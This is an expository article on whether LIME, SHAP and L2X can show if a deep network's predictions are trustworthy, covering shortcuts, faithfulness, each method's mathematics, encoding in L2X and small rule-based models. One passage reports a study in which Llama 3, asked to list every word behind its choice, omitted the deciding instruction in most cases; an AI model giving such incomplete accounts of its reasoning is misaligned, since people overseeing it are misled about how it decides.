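# Can LIME, SHAP and L2X show whether a deep network's predictions are trustworthy?

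## What explainers are for and what makes a prediction trustworthy

LIME, SHAP and L2X explain the predictions of trained machine-learning models. Each takes a model and one input it has scored, such as a product review, and returns the parts of the input that mattered most to the score. Developers, auditors and users read these explanations to judge whether a prediction rests on good reasons. Most of the demand comes from the use of deep neural networks, because the intermediate numbers in a network's long chain of non-linear functions mean little to a human reader.

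On the website BeerAdvocate, drinkers describe a beer in free text and separately rate its appearance, aroma, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and other aspects. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained neural networks to predict these ratings from the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) trained a network of the same design on palate ratings and ran LIME, SHAP and L2X on its predictions. The last stage of this network receives only the words that an earlier stage passes on. For one review, the earlier stage passed on only "gorgeous", but LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, and L2X favored "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing". A reader who used these explanations to decide whether to trust the rating would be weighing the wrong words. "Mouthfeel" might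 reassure them because it is nearly a synonym of palate, while "lacing", the foam that clings to the glass, might make them hesitate because it concerns appearance.

The network in this example is the target model, the trained model whose predictions someone wants to explain. An explainer is the method that produces the explanation. LIME, SHAP and L2X are post-hoc explainers, which work on a model after its training and leave it unchanged. In text, they score tokens, which are single words or punctuation marks. Camburu's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, contrasts such methods with self-explanatory models like the beer network, which has a built-in stage for selecting words. The thesis also distinguishes explanations of a single prediction from explanations of a whole model. Most research concerns single predictions, partly because a simple global summary is unlikely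 to capture every irregularity that a large network has learned.

Explainers differ in what they return. A feature-additive explainer, such as LIME or SHAP, gives each token a signed weight. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) expresses the relation between these weights and the prediction as w₁ + … + wₙ ≈ m(x) − m(b), where m(x) is the model's prediction and m(b) is its output for a baseline input that carries no information. If a network outputs 0.8 for a review and 0.5 for an empty text, weights of +0.3 for "smooth", +0.1 for "rich" and −0.1 for "thin" would account for the difference. A feature-selective explainer, such as L2X, returns a small set of tokens that should by themselves lead the model to almost the same prediction. An example-based explainer returns the training examples that most influenced the prediction.

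*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who uses one to trace an error to a misleading feature. It also discusses American lenders, who must by law notify rejected applicants of the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers have proposed using explainers to write those notices. If the explanation is wrong, the clinician relies on the wrong grounds, the developer repairs the wrong thing, and the applicant receives a false reason.

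### Correct predictions and trustworthy ones

A prediction is correct if it matches the true answer. It is trustworthy if the model made it for reasons that will probably still hold in the setting where people use the model. A correct prediction can be untrustworthy if the model relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a good reason for the prediction.

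In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It labeled 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When the researchers tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained a second version after removing many of the features that would not generalize. This version scored lower on newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the version that generalized worse.

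Some shortcuts can be more dangerous than relying on message headers. Camburu describes a medical dataset in which pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than others. They were at higher risk, but more of them survived because doctors treated them sooner and more attentively. A model that learns this pattern will rate asthmatic patients as low-risk, and it will often be right on past records. If a hospital used the model to decide who can wait, these patients would lose the prompt, attentive care that had lowered their death rate.

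Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured the effect using shortcuts they created. They pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and, in one version, added a colored square in the corner that matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images, compared with 10% by chance. As the match rate rose, the network became more accurate on test images with the same match rate and less accurate on test images with randomly assigned squares.

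The beer reviews contain a shortcut that nobody planted, because drinkers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others. A network can therefore predict the palate rating fairly well from praise of another aspect. Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between ratings, and they trained on less correlated subsets of the reviews to reduce this problem. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) documents the same problem in a select-then-predict network. During its first seven passes through the aroma or palate data, this network selected sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of the reviews.

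A wrong prediction can also rest on sensible grounds. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME traced the mistake to the fretboard, and they argue that such an explanation should increase trust in the network. But one reasonable prediction is weak evidence that the whole model is trustworthy. They distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and they recommend examining a varied set of explained predictions before trusting a model.

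### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its prediction without the reader being able to tell. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the target model used to reach its prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. For instance, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in its training ties them to the target model's computation.

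Their worst case is a judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's reasoning. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge wary. They add that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility, even when the raters believe they are judging faithfulness.

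Dembinsky and colleagues tested training methods that penalize a network when its explanation strays from the object in the picture. These methods raised the agreement between explanation and object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that used the object's outline to alter the training images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These results show that a network whose explanations look better does not necessarily perform better. They do not transfer directly to LIME, SHAP or L2X, because the explanations were gradient maps and the penalty acted on them during training.

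Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. Researchers still have no single scale for measuring this. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which tests whether the chosen words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether deleting them destroys it. For example, a network might output 0.9 if a review contains "smooth finish" or "rich body", and 0.5 otherwise. For a review with both phrases, the explanation {smooth, finish} is perfectly sufficient, but deleting those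 words changes nothing because "rich body" remains. The explanation {smooth, rich} is insufficient, but deleting those words breaks both phrases and drops the score to 0.5. Neither measure is mistaken, but they use different definitions of what it means for words to matter, so anyone who reports a faithfulness score has to say which definition it uses.

### Three steps from explanation to verdict

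An explanation helps a reader judge a prediction only if it is faithful to the model, the reader notices any bad reason it contains, and the reader acts correctly on what it reveals. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful to a model requires some knowledge of the model that does not depend on the explainer. Researchers can get this knowledge by using models small enough to inspect directly, networks built so that certain words cannot affect the prediction, or features and faults that they plant themselves. They can get more indirect evidence by deleting the highlighted words, or by retraining the model without the training examples identified by the explainer. Readers' opinions of an explanation are not evidence of its faithfulness.

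Whether readers notice a shortcut depends on what they know and what the shortcut looks like. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number predicted the diagnosis. Almost anyone would see that an ID number is a bad reason for a diagnosis, but general praise for a beer, given as the reason for its palate rating, is easier to miss. Even the faithful explanation in the opening example needs interpreting, because "gorgeous" is a good reason if the drinker was describing how the beer feels in the mouth and a shortcut if the drinker was describing its color. The evidence on whether people notice shortcuts comes from experiments in which researchers who know the model's fault show people explanations and ask what the model is relying on.

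Experiments on the last step record whether people accept a prediction, which of two models they choose, or whether their repairs improve a faulty model. Camburu warns that unfaithful explanations can lead people to trust hazardous models and distrust reliable ones. In the thesis's version of the beer example, the top tokens from L2X include "and" and a comma, although the network had used an informative word. A reader who saw those tokens would probably trust the network less.

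Users can make better decisions with an explanation that does not reflect the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted tokens had no connection to the model's reasons.

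### Four customary ways of evaluating explainers

Camburu and colleagues list four common kinds of test for explainers. One applies the explainer to a model simple enough for people to see the reasons for its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. In this kind of test, researchers know for certain which features the model used, but the result may not carry over to large networks.

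Synthetic tasks let researchers test explainers on networks of any size, not just on simple models. The researcher invents data in which only certain features determine the label, trains a network on it, and checks whether the explainer finds those features. The L2X paper uses four such tasks, including an XOR problem, where the label depends on two features jointly and on neither alone. Camburu and colleagues object that a network may learn a simpler function from artificial data than real text would require, which makes the network easier to explain. Unless the network has learned the task as intended, it may also use different features from the ones that determine the label.

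A popular alternative is circular because it assumes that a real, accurate network behaves sensibly. The test assumes, for example, that a network judging the sentiment of a text relies on adjectives and adverbs that express sentiment, or that a network predicting whether a verb is singular or plural relies on the subject. The explainer then scores well if it highlights those words. But people use explainers to find out whether the network has good reasons for its predictions, which this test takes for granted. An explainer that correctly identified "Posting" as the reason for a prediction of atheism would score badly, while a program that highlighted sensible-looking words without examining the network would score well on every network, sound or faulty. High accuracy does not justify the assumption, as the newsgroup classifier shows. For the beer review, Camburu and colleagues note that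 human judges who assumed sensible behavior could well have accepted the words from L2X.

The remaining test asks people to predict the model. They study some of its predictions along with explanations, then guess its outputs on other inputs. The better explainer is the one that helps people guess more accurately. Camburu and colleagues consider this a good but expensive proxy for real use. It avoids the circularity because the right answer is whatever the model outputs, sensible or not. But if people also see explanations for the new inputs, an explanation can give the output away, as the punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would on a yes-or-no question. People would then guess well without having learned anything about the model's reasons.

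## How LIME, Kernel SHAP and L2X produce their scores

Suppose a network outputs 0.7 for the beer review "smooth but slightly thin". It starts from 0.5, adds 0.3 if the text contains "smooth", subtracts 0.2 if it contains "thin", and adds 0.1 if it contains both "slightly" and "thin". "But" has no effect. Real networks are far more complicated, and all three explainers treat the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Knowing the rule makes it easier to follow where each explainer's scores come from.

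### LIME

LIME fits a simple model that imitates the target model on texts similar to the one it is explaining. It represents each text as a row of digits, one for each word of the original, with 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The full review is (1, 1, 1, 1) and "smooth thin" is (1, 0, 0, 1). The target model may work with word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, but Ribeiro and colleagues use the binary form so that people can read the explanation.

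The algorithm first makes altered copies of the text. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many words to keep and then which ones. It runs the target model on every copy and records the output. In the example, the model outputs 0.6 for "smooth but thin", 0.4 for "but slightly thin" and 0.3 for "but thin".

Next, LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

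Here x is the original text, z is the altered copy, D is a distance (cosine distance for text) and σ is the width of the neighborhood. With σ = 0.25, a copy of the four-word review has a weight of about 0.75 if it lacks one word, 0.25 if it lacks two and 0.02 if it lacks three.

The last step is to fit the simple model. Its general form is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(m, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where ξ(x) is the explanation, m is the target model, and G is a family of models that people can read, such as linear models or decision trees. L measures how badly the candidate g imitates m near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and define L as the weighted squared error,

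L = Σ πₓ(z) × (m(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the binary form of z and the sum runs over all the copies. They set Ω to infinity for any model that uses more than K words, so K is the length of the explanation. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long. LIME therefore chooses them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits the chosen words by weighted least squares, in which closer copies count for more.

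For the review with K = 3 and a large number of copies, LIME drops "but" and assigns about +0.30 to "smooth", −0.12 to "thin" and +0.08 to "slightly". The last two weights are compromises, because "slightly" adds 0.1 next to "thin" and nothing elsewhere, and a linear model has no term for that condition. A narrower neighborhood would move the weights toward +0.10 for "slightly" and −0.10 for "thin", the effects of deleting each word from the full review. A very wide one would move them to about +0.06 and −0.14. The target model is the same in every case, so a LIME weight can't be interpreted without knowing the neighborhood.

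Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If the target model is highly non-linear even near the input, no linear explanation may be faithful, though the explanation's error on the altered copies gives some indication of this. The binary representation can also be too limited to explain the model's behavior. Their example is a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of image patches can explain. Similarly, a list of present and absent words can't explain how a network responds to word order.

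Running the target model takes most of the computing time. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees. It took about ten minutes per prediction for Inception, a large image network of the time.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a baseline plus a weight for each feature that is present. They then proposed three properties that these weights should satisfy.

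- Local accuracy: the baseline and the weights add up exactly to the model's output for the input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input has a weight of zero.
- Consistency: suppose that adding a feature raises the output of one model at least as much as that of another, whatever other features are present. Then its weight for the first model is at least as high as its weight for the second.

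LIME's weights need not satisfy these conditions. In the example, its linear model has a baseline of about 0.43, but the network outputs 0.5 for an empty text.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of weights has all three properties. They drew on results from cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide a payoff among players who produced it together. The weights are the Shapley values:

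φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the weight of feature i, n is the number of features, and S runs through every subset of the other features, including the empty one, with |S| as its size. The value function v gives the model's output when only the features in a subset are present, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S.

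The factor in the first bracket comes from counting the orders in which the review's words can be added one at a time. The Shapley value of "slightly" is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over all 24 possible orders. "Slightly" adds 0.1 if "thin" is already there, which happens in half of the orders, so its value is +0.05, compared with +0.08 from LIME.

### What takes the place of an absent word

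The formula requires an output v(S) for every subset S of features, but most models accept only complete inputs, so someone has to decide how to define v(S). In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call this "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based explanation and distinguish three common definitions.

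The simplest is to fill every gap from one fixed reference input, r:

v(S) = m(x_S, r_rest)

Here x_S means the features in S with their actual values, and the subscript "rest" marks the features outside S. The reference can be a blank text, a gray image or the average of the data. Deleting words, as in the review, is also a choice of reference.

A marginal value function fills the gaps from many other inputs and averages the results:

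v(S) = E[ m(x_S, X_rest) ]

where X is a random input from the data. To remove "slightly" from the review, one would put in whatever other reviews have in that position, regardless of the words around it. Some of the resulting texts would make no sense, such as "smooth but brewery thin".

A conditional value function averages only over inputs that agree with the features that remain:

v(S) = E[ m(X) | X_S = x_S ]

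It would replace "slightly" with words that could plausibly appear between "smooth but" and "thin", such as "too" or "rather". This keeps the texts realistic but requires a good model of which words occur together, and that model can be wrong.

The marginal and conditional versions generally give different Shapley values for the same prediction unless the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. The uniqueness theorem does not determine which version to use, because it applies only after someone has chosen the value function.

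Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version. To make the computation practical, they assume that the features are independent, which turns the conditional version into the marginal one. They can also assume that the model is linear, which lets them replace the absent features with their averages. So the software's output can differ from the SHAP values as defined, even if the software evaluates every subset.

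### Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula treats one feature at a time. Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together with a weighted linear regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's objective yields Shapley values if one drops the complexity term Ω and replaces the distance-based weights with

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and for the full set. In practice this means that the linear model must match the value function exactly in those two cases, which secures local accuracy.

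For a four-word review, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to a subset of one word, 0.125 to two words and 0.25 to three. A single remaining word therefore counts as much as a review with one word missing, whereas in the LIME example those weights were 0.02 and 0.75. LIME describes the model's behavior close to the actual review, while Kernel SHAP describes an average over the whole range between an empty text and the full one, so they can disagree about "slightly" without either being wrong.

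The four-word review has only 16 subsets, but a text of 30 words has more than a billion. Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates a sample of subsets and solves the regression on those, which introduces sampling error that much recent work tries to reduce. The original method draws subsets in proportion to the weights above. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, solves the same regression with a different sampling rule. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that this rule amounts to making every subset size equally likely, and that the number of samples needed for a fixed accuracy is guaranteed to grow only slightly faster than the number of features. PolySHAP adds terms for combinations of features to the regression, so it could represent the joint effect of "slightly" and "thin" directly.

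Another proposal, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026), never draws the same subset twice and gives an estimated error for each value. That error shrinks to zero once the method has evaluated every subset. It includes only the error from sampling, so it can be tiny even when the value is wrong because the value function fills in missing features badly.

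Other variants are faster but less general. Deep SHAP works only on neural networks. It passes contributions backward through the layers and replaces each non-linear step with a linear approximation. FastSHAP, which Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Explainability as statistical inference*, trains a separate network to output approximate Shapley values in a single pass.

### L2X

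L2X also trains a network to do the explaining, but its output is a selection of words, with no signed weights. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, set out to find, for each input, the k features that are most informative about the target model's output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The goal is

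maximize I(X_S; Y), where S contains k features

Here Y is the target model's output, which Chen and colleagues treat as a class with a probability, and X_S is the selected part of the input. For the review, Y could be "favorable" with probability 0.7 and "unfavorable" with probability 0.3. The ideal solution selects the words that would best predict these probabilities without the rest of the review.

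Computing this directly would require P(Y | X_S), the distribution of the target model's output given only the selected words, and a black box does not supply it. L2X uses a second neural network, g, to approximate it. The approximation leads to a lower bound:

I(X_S; Y) ≥ E[ log g(Y | X_S) ] + constant

The two sides are equal if g predicts the output from the selected words as well as possible. Raising the right-hand side raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. L2X does this by training g together with a selector network that assigns each word an importance score. During training, g receives the embeddings of the selected words and a row of zeros in place of every other word.

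There is an obstacle. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, and a word is either in the selection or out of it, so a small change in its score usually changes nothing. L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the hard choice with a nearly hard one. If pᵢ is the probability that the selector assigns to word i, the trick computes

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ) / τ)

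Gᵢ is random noise drawn independently for each word from a Gumbel distribution. The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a discrete choice.

Suppose the selector assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "smooth", 0.05 to "but", 0.15 to "slightly" and 0.30 to "thin", and the noise values for these words are 0.2, 0.5, −0.3 and 1.0. With τ = 1, "thin" receives 0.50 and "smooth" 0.38, so neither word is clearly selected. With τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use, "thin" receives 0.95, "smooth" 0.05 and the other two almost nothing. The four resulting values change smoothly with the selector's probabilities, so training can adjust the selector.

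To select k words, L2X repeats the draw k times and keeps each word's highest value. If V is the resulting list, the training objective becomes

maximize over θ and α: E[ Σ over y of P(y | x) × log g_α(y | V_θ ⊙ x) ]

where θ and α are the adjustable numbers in the selector and in g, P(y | x) is the target model's output for the complete input, and ⊙ means that each word's embedding is multiplied by its entry in V. Two draws can land on the same word, so a training step may use fewer than k.

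After training, L2X drops the noise, runs the selector once on a new text and returns the k highest-scoring words. This is much faster than LIME or Kernel SHAP, which need thousands of runs of the target model for every explanation. But L2X never runs the target model on a partial text. Its evidence that the selected words matter is that a different network, g, can predict the target model's output from them.

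The user must also choose k before training, and it is the same for every input. With k = 2, L2X could not report all three words that affect the score of "smooth but slightly thin". With k = 4, it would have to include "but". Longer reviews have the same problem, since the score of one may depend on a single phrase and the score of another on a dozen. INVASE, a related method, lets the number of features vary by penalizing the selector for each one it uses, but the user must still set the size of the penalty.

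### How a selector can encode the answer

The selector receives the whole text and trains jointly with the network that is given its selection, so the two could learn to use the choice of word as a signal for the target model's output. Researchers call this encoding. For example, the selector could learn to pick "smooth" whenever the target model's output for the full text is high and "but" whenever it is low. The second network could then recover the output from which word it received, and the explanation would score perfectly on the training objective. A reader would conclude that "but" drives low ratings, when it has no effect on them.

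Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this happens. They ran L2X on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and let it select only one pixel per image. The second network identified the digit 96.0% of the time, close to the 97.8% of a network that saw the whole image. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the image itself and encoded its answer in the pixel's position.

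EVAL-X is an evaluator network built to detect when L2X encodes the label in its choice of pixels. It trains on randomly chosen subsets of the input. Since random choices contain no information about the label, EVAL-X learns only what the pixels' values indicate. Given the pixels L2X selected, it identified 11.4% of the digits, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. These tests measured accuracy against the true labels. When L2X explains a trained model, it learns from that model's outputs instead, but the objective has the same form, so L2X can still encode the answer in its choice of pixels.

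Jethani and colleagues also proved that the objective can favor encoding. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a jointly trained method that penalizes each selected feature optimizes its objective by selecting at most one. The result also applies to L2X if the user sets k to the smallest number that preserves accuracy, which many users would consider good practice.

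A subtler form of encoding hides features that determine which other features matter. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on hot drink sales in cold weather and iced drink sales in warm weather. If the selector picks hot drink sales on cold days and iced drink sales on warm days, the second network can infer the weather from the choice. The explanation can then omit temperature, although it matters every day. Jethani and colleagues tested L2X on three synthetic datasets with a switching feature of this kind and found that it selected the feature in only 24%, 31% and 62% of cases.

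Something similar can happen with text. Networks that select words and then predict from them, like the beer network of Lei and colleagues, also train both stages together. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes a failure called degeneration, in which the selecting stage settles on trivial patterns that happen to separate the classes, and the predicting stage learns to predict from them. Punctuation could be such a pattern. L2X's top tokens for the beer review include "and" and the comma, which may be signs of degeneration. But L2X would also select such tokens if k were larger than the number of useful words, and we cannot tell from the list alone which of these happened.

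#### Proposed remedies

Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X, which trains the predicting network and the selector separately. The predicting network learns from random subsets of features, as EVAL-X does, and the selector then learns to pick features that this network can use. Because the selector's choices don't influence the predicting network's training, the selector cannot signal the label through which features it picks. On the digits, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy, and 86.7% under EVAL-X. It also selected the switching feature every time in the synthetic data. However, the predicting network's task is harder because it must predict from any subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with every added feature.

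REAL-X does not rule out encoding if the explanation has to be very short. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding if the choice of features gives information about the label that the features' values do not. In one of the paper's tests, a colored patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, and REAL-X had to select one patch out of four. For every image, it selected the relevant animal picture and left out the color. It could hardly have done better with one patch, so the omission is partly due to the limit. An auditor who asks for a short explanation may therefore get one that leaves out a feature that controls which other features matter.

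Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in explanations written by a language model. They gave Llama 3 short movie reviews with two adjectives, one for the reviewer's day and one for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model to list every word it had based its choice on. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective described it.

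Other researchers attribute the leakage to the zeros that mark unselected features, since the second network can use them to locate the gaps exactly. Senetaire and colleagues fill the gaps with random values that are plausible given the selected features. They tested this on images of a digit and a piece of clothing side by side in random order, with the digit as the label, so any selected pixel on the clothing was an error. Random filling produced fewer such errors than the zeros of L2X or REAL-X, although the selector in these experiments was part of the model and did not explain an existing one. Ellinson and colleagues use a version that needs less computation because it draws each replacement value separately, like the marginal value function. The second network could still detect a gap from an unnatural combination of values, but that is much harder than detecting a zero. They found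 no leakage in their experiments, even with strongly correlated features. However, they tested only synthetic data, credit records, digit images and gene measurements, so it is unclear how well the method works on words.

Checking an explanation for encoding is also difficult. One common test removes the selected features, retrains a network on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy. Puli and colleagues proved that this test can give a perfect score to an explanation that encodes. EVAL-X is better, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues found a simple way to defeat it in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). For each movie review, they took a classifier's prediction and listed the ten words in the review most typical of that prediction in the training data, without looking at how the classifier had reached it. EVAL-X predicted the correct label from these words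 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews, so it did not flag them.

Words such as "wonderful" and "superb" do indicate a favorable review, so EVAL-X is right to predict the label from them, but the classifier may have relied on other words. This suggests a limit of the whole approach. If the code were removed from L2X, its selections would be informative about the output, as its objective requires, but they could still differ from the words the target model used.

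### The three methods compared

The costs in this table exclude the training of the target model.

| | LIME | Kernel SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the target model on | Thousands of copies of the input with random words deleted | Subsets of the input, with the gaps filled according to the value function | Complete training inputs only, and nothing when it explains a new input |
| Returns | Signed weights for up to K words | A signed weight for every feature, with a sum equal to the prediction minus the baseline | The k highest-ranked features, without signs |
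| Assumes | A linear model is accurate near the input, and the neighborhood has a sensible width | The value function suits the question, and usually that features are independent | One k suits every input, and the second network relies on the content of the selected words |
| Costs | Thousands of runs per explanation | 2ⁿ runs for exact values, or thousands with sampling error | Training two networks, then one run of the selector per explanation |

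## Analysis of small models whose rules are fully known

Two explainers can disagree about a prediction even when both work exactly as designed. Camburu and colleagues demonstrated this with models that consist of a few written rules, so anyone can see how each prediction comes about. One of these models scores a movie review by the first rule that applies:

1. A review that contains "very good" scores 0.9.
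2. A review that contains "nice" scores 0.7.
3. A review that contains "good" scores 0.6.
4. Any other review scores 0.

The sentence "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" scores 0.9 under the first rule. Even though the rules are known, there is more than one defensible answer to the question of which words mattered.

### One prediction with two correct explanations

Only "very", "good" and "nice" can affect the score, so every other word has a Shapley value of 0. These three words can be put back into the text in six orders, each word in its original place. The table shows how much the score rises when each word is added.

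| Order of adding | "very" | "good" | "nice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| very, good, nice | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| good, very, nice | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| good, nice, very | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| nice, very, good | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| nice, good, very | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.117 | 0.417 | 0.367 |

Apart from rounding, the three averages add up to the review's score of 0.9.

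A feature-selective explainer looks for a minimal sufficient subset, a set of words that yields the prediction on its own but no longer does if any word is removed. Here the subset is {very, good}. Together those words score 0.9, while "good" alone scores 0.6 and "very" alone scores 0. No other set qualifies, because a text missing either word never reaches 0.9.

"Nice" has three times the Shapley value of "very" but is missing from the minimal sufficient subset. Both explanations are correct. The first rule determines the full review's score and doesn't involve "nice", so "very" and "good" explain the 0.9. The Shapley values describe how the score depends on the words across all shortened versions of the review. In many of those versions, "nice" sets the score to 0.7, while "very" has no effect unless "good" is also present.

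LIME can produce yet another set of weights. With a very narrow neighborhood, its weights approach the effects of deleting one word at a time: 0.2 for "very", 0.2 for "good" and 0 for "nice". Deleting "very" or "good" lowers the score only from 0.9 to 0.7, because "nice" then determines the score.

A disagreement between SHAP and L2X therefore does not by itself show that either has failed. Camburu and colleagues complain that researchers often write as if each prediction had a single true explanation. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared L2X with Shapley-based methods on synthetic tasks that have the same answer under both definitions. A review like "The movie was good" also has the same answer under both, because it contains only one of the phrases in the rules. The comparison is fair in such cases, but it can hide the fact that the methods have different targets.

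Appeals to intuition do not settle which target is right. Lundberg and Lee told participants about three players who earn money according to the highest score among them. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, and the participants divided the money as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee report neither the number of participants nor the instructions they received. They also cite a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. For inputs of 1 and 3, the Shapley values are 0.5 each (with zeros as the baseline), but crediting the whole output to the 1 seems equally natural. Integrated Gradients, a feature-additive method that adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input, gives all the credit to the 1. Its inventors called the choice between the two answers subjective.

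### Redundant words, cancelling words and artifacts of deletion

Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets each leave out information that the other can supply. Shapley values, for example, can hide redundancy between words. The second rule gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7, with Shapley values of 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". A model that simply adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" produces the same score and the same Shapley values. Yet deleting "good" lowers the additive model's score to 0.4 and doesn't change the score under the second rule. The minimal sufficient subsets show this difference, because they are {nice} for the second rule and {nice, good} for the additive model.

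Minimal sufficient subsets do worse when features cancel each other out. Another of the rule models scores a beer's appearance, smell and taste, adds the scores, and limits the total to the range from −1 to 1. In "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", the three phrases are worth 1, 0.6 and −0.6, so the total is 1. "Amazing appearance" reaches that total alone, so it is a minimal sufficient subset. Someone who saw only this phrase would not learn that the model counted the bad taste against the beer.

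Shapley values do include the bad taste, but they don't show that it exactly offsets the good smell. When each phrase is treated as a single feature, the values are 0.9 for the appearance, 0.5 for the smell and −0.4 for the taste. The smell and taste values differ in size because the model's score is capped at 1. A good smell adds nothing to a text already at 1, and a bad taste subtracts nothing from a text whose total would otherwise be 1.6. The values are more misleading when the phrases are split into words. Camburu and colleagues report word-level values of 0.15 for "smell" and only 0.03 for "taste", although the model treats the aspects alike.

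Deletion can also create effects that have nothing to do with the original prediction. A third model scores only a beer's smell and assigns each opinion word to the nearest aspect word. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it outputs −0.3 because of "peculiar". But deleting "Tastes" makes "smell" the nearest aspect word to "horrible", and the score falls to −1. "Tastes" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", and "horrible" gets −0.14. If the review said "amazing" instead of "horrible", the prediction would still be −0.3, but the Shapley values would change considerably. The minimal sufficient subset for the original review, {peculiar, smell}, describes the model's reasoning well.

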